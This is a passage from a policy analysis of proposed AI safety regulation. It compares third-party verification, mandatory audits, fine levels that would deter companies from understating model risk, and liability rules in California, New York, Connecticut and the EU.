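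In the announcement, the governor promised "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" but didn't specify whether verifiers would have to work inside the companies, so it's unclear how much they would see. A verifier who visits after each training run can read what the company has prepared, but one who works on site might also hear that a team has quietly changed its assumptions.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license verifiers, could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise, and should consider having officials assign verifiers to companies. The report recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It also recommends making developers disclose how much computing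 power they use to automate AI development, which would give outsiders some of the evidence they lacked in the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration.

The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law, and members could introduce bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and on the power to shut down dangerous models. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. The Los Angeles Times reports that the plan also aims to make auditors perform accurate risk assessments and not just "regulatory theater". A bill could achieve this only if it defined the verifier's task to include checking the risk estimate.

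### Several assessors and separate steps

None of the laws described here requires several assessors to estimate the same risk independently, or different people to assess the separate steps of an attack. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to decomposition, because it requires developers to model how a risk could lead to harm. But one team at the company may build the model, choose every probability and multiply them together. The Code refers to outside "evaluators" in the plural, but a company could hire one firm to test for biological dangers and another for cyberattacks, and get no second opinion on either.

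The open letter from more than 200 researchers goes further than the laws. Jefferson Public Radio reports that it urges developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety specialists, but they will advise on standards, not on the risk of any particular model.

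Legislators could add either safeguard without deciding how dangerous AI is. For example, a law could require three assessors to submit estimates before seeing each other's, and require the developer to publish all three. The main practical obstacle is the shortage of qualified assessors.

### Maximum fines and the gains from a release

The table uses the earlier calculation of when understatement is worthwhile to show how much the maximum fines could deter it. The calculation assumed that understating a risk raised a model's chance of passing by 0.4 and that the chance of detection was 0.2. Under these assumptions, a penalty deters understatement only if it is more than twice what the release is worth.

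| Fine | Maximum | Most a release could be worth before understatement pays |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| New York RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| EU, developer with $20 billion turnover | $600 million | $300 million |
| EU, developer with $60 billion turnover | $1.8 billion | $900 million |

In the original example, releasing the model was worth $500 million, so the penalty had to exceed $1 billion. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. Prosecutors might count several false statements as separate violations, but they would need more than a thousand. The European fine would be large enough only for a developer with worldwide turnover above about $33 billion.

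Better detection would help more in Europe than in California. If stronger whistleblower protection raised the chance of detection to 0.5, the necessary penalty would fall to $400 million, which the Commission could impose on a developer with a turnover of just over $13 billion. California's $1 million fine would still be 400 times too small, and even with certain detection it would offset an expected gain of at most $1 million.

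Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets one. But a company risks more than a fine. The Commission can withdraw the company's model from the European market, which could take away the gain itself. If a state found that a company had lied about a catastrophic risk, the company could lose customers and have a weaker defence in private lawsuits. SB 53 therefore works mainly by forcing companies to make public statements that others can use against them.

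### The dispute over mandatory audits

One argument for making audits compulsory is that auditors now depend on companies to invite them back. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her that they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR described the same "soft pressure" at a California Senate hearing, according to CalMatters. A law that guaranteed access would remove that pressure if it also prevented companies from choosing a different evaluator the next time.

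Bauer-Kahan also worries that companies test their models to reassure the public rather than to find problems. Supporters of mandates point out that a company can end a voluntary programme when it becomes inconvenient. In *Required Evaluations* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded that required independent evaluations, where warranted, would provide a check on false claims and encourage better evaluation methods. OpenAI had told the agency that voluntary commitments should be enough for matters such as testing before release.

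O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits support this warning, since they produced false readings. But changing the terms of the audits made them much more accurate, even though they remained compulsory.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests two changes to those terms. Companies and governments could pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. Evaluators could also share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. This would expose evaluators who did the minimum, but only if the company's redactions left enough to assess.

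Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for small businesses. The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That would be a serious burden for a start-up, but $500,000 is only 0.1% of the cost of the $500 million release in the example. SB 53 also already exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. A real assessment of a frontier model would cost more, since it could occupy six specialists for months, but it would still be cheap compared with developing the model.

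NTIA lists ways to reduce the cost, such as common standards and "structured transparency", in which auditors ask specific questions instead of receiving all the underlying data. Structured transparency would also protect trade secrets, but it works only for problems the auditor already suspects. For example, Anthropic overlooked its missing biological filters, and an auditor with a fixed list of questions might not have asked about them either.

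Critics also doubt that anyone is ready to do the audits. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because auditors have no objective standards and the public cannot judge their quality. A registry might then lend authority to bad audits. California has partly addressed this by scheduling the criteria for verifiers before the registry. Schwab argues that legislators should not wait for perfect standards, because a legal requirement would give officials a reason to develop them.

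Standards alone will not supply enough qualified assessors. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety among the fields an evaluation may need to cover. They also recommend that auditors examine the incentives inside a company. This would be especially useful for detecting understated risk, because an auditor could find out whether the people who estimate a model's risk earn a bonus when it ships. A mandate that covered every AI company at once would create more work than the few qualified assessors could do and draw in unqualified ones, which is an argument for starting with the largest developers.

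Liability has caused the most disagreement. Under the first version of SB 813 that legislators considered, if a certified developer's model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813*. Supporters of such protections argue that companies need a reward for submitting to a voluntary audit. Critics reply that when a company chooses its own certifier, a lenient one would let it release its model and also make it harder to sue.

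Legislators removed the presumption. The enacted law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a company can cite a favourable audit and an injured person can cite its warnings. This is fairer, but it may discourage companies from volunteering for audits, because a critical audit would now be evidence against them. Connecticut is trying a compromise. AI Frontiers reports that the state will approve up to five verification organizations in a pilot programme, and that their certification will help a company in court without fully protecting it. Companies would not need this reward if audits were compulsory, which gives legislators who want to avoid liability shields another reason to prefer a mandate.
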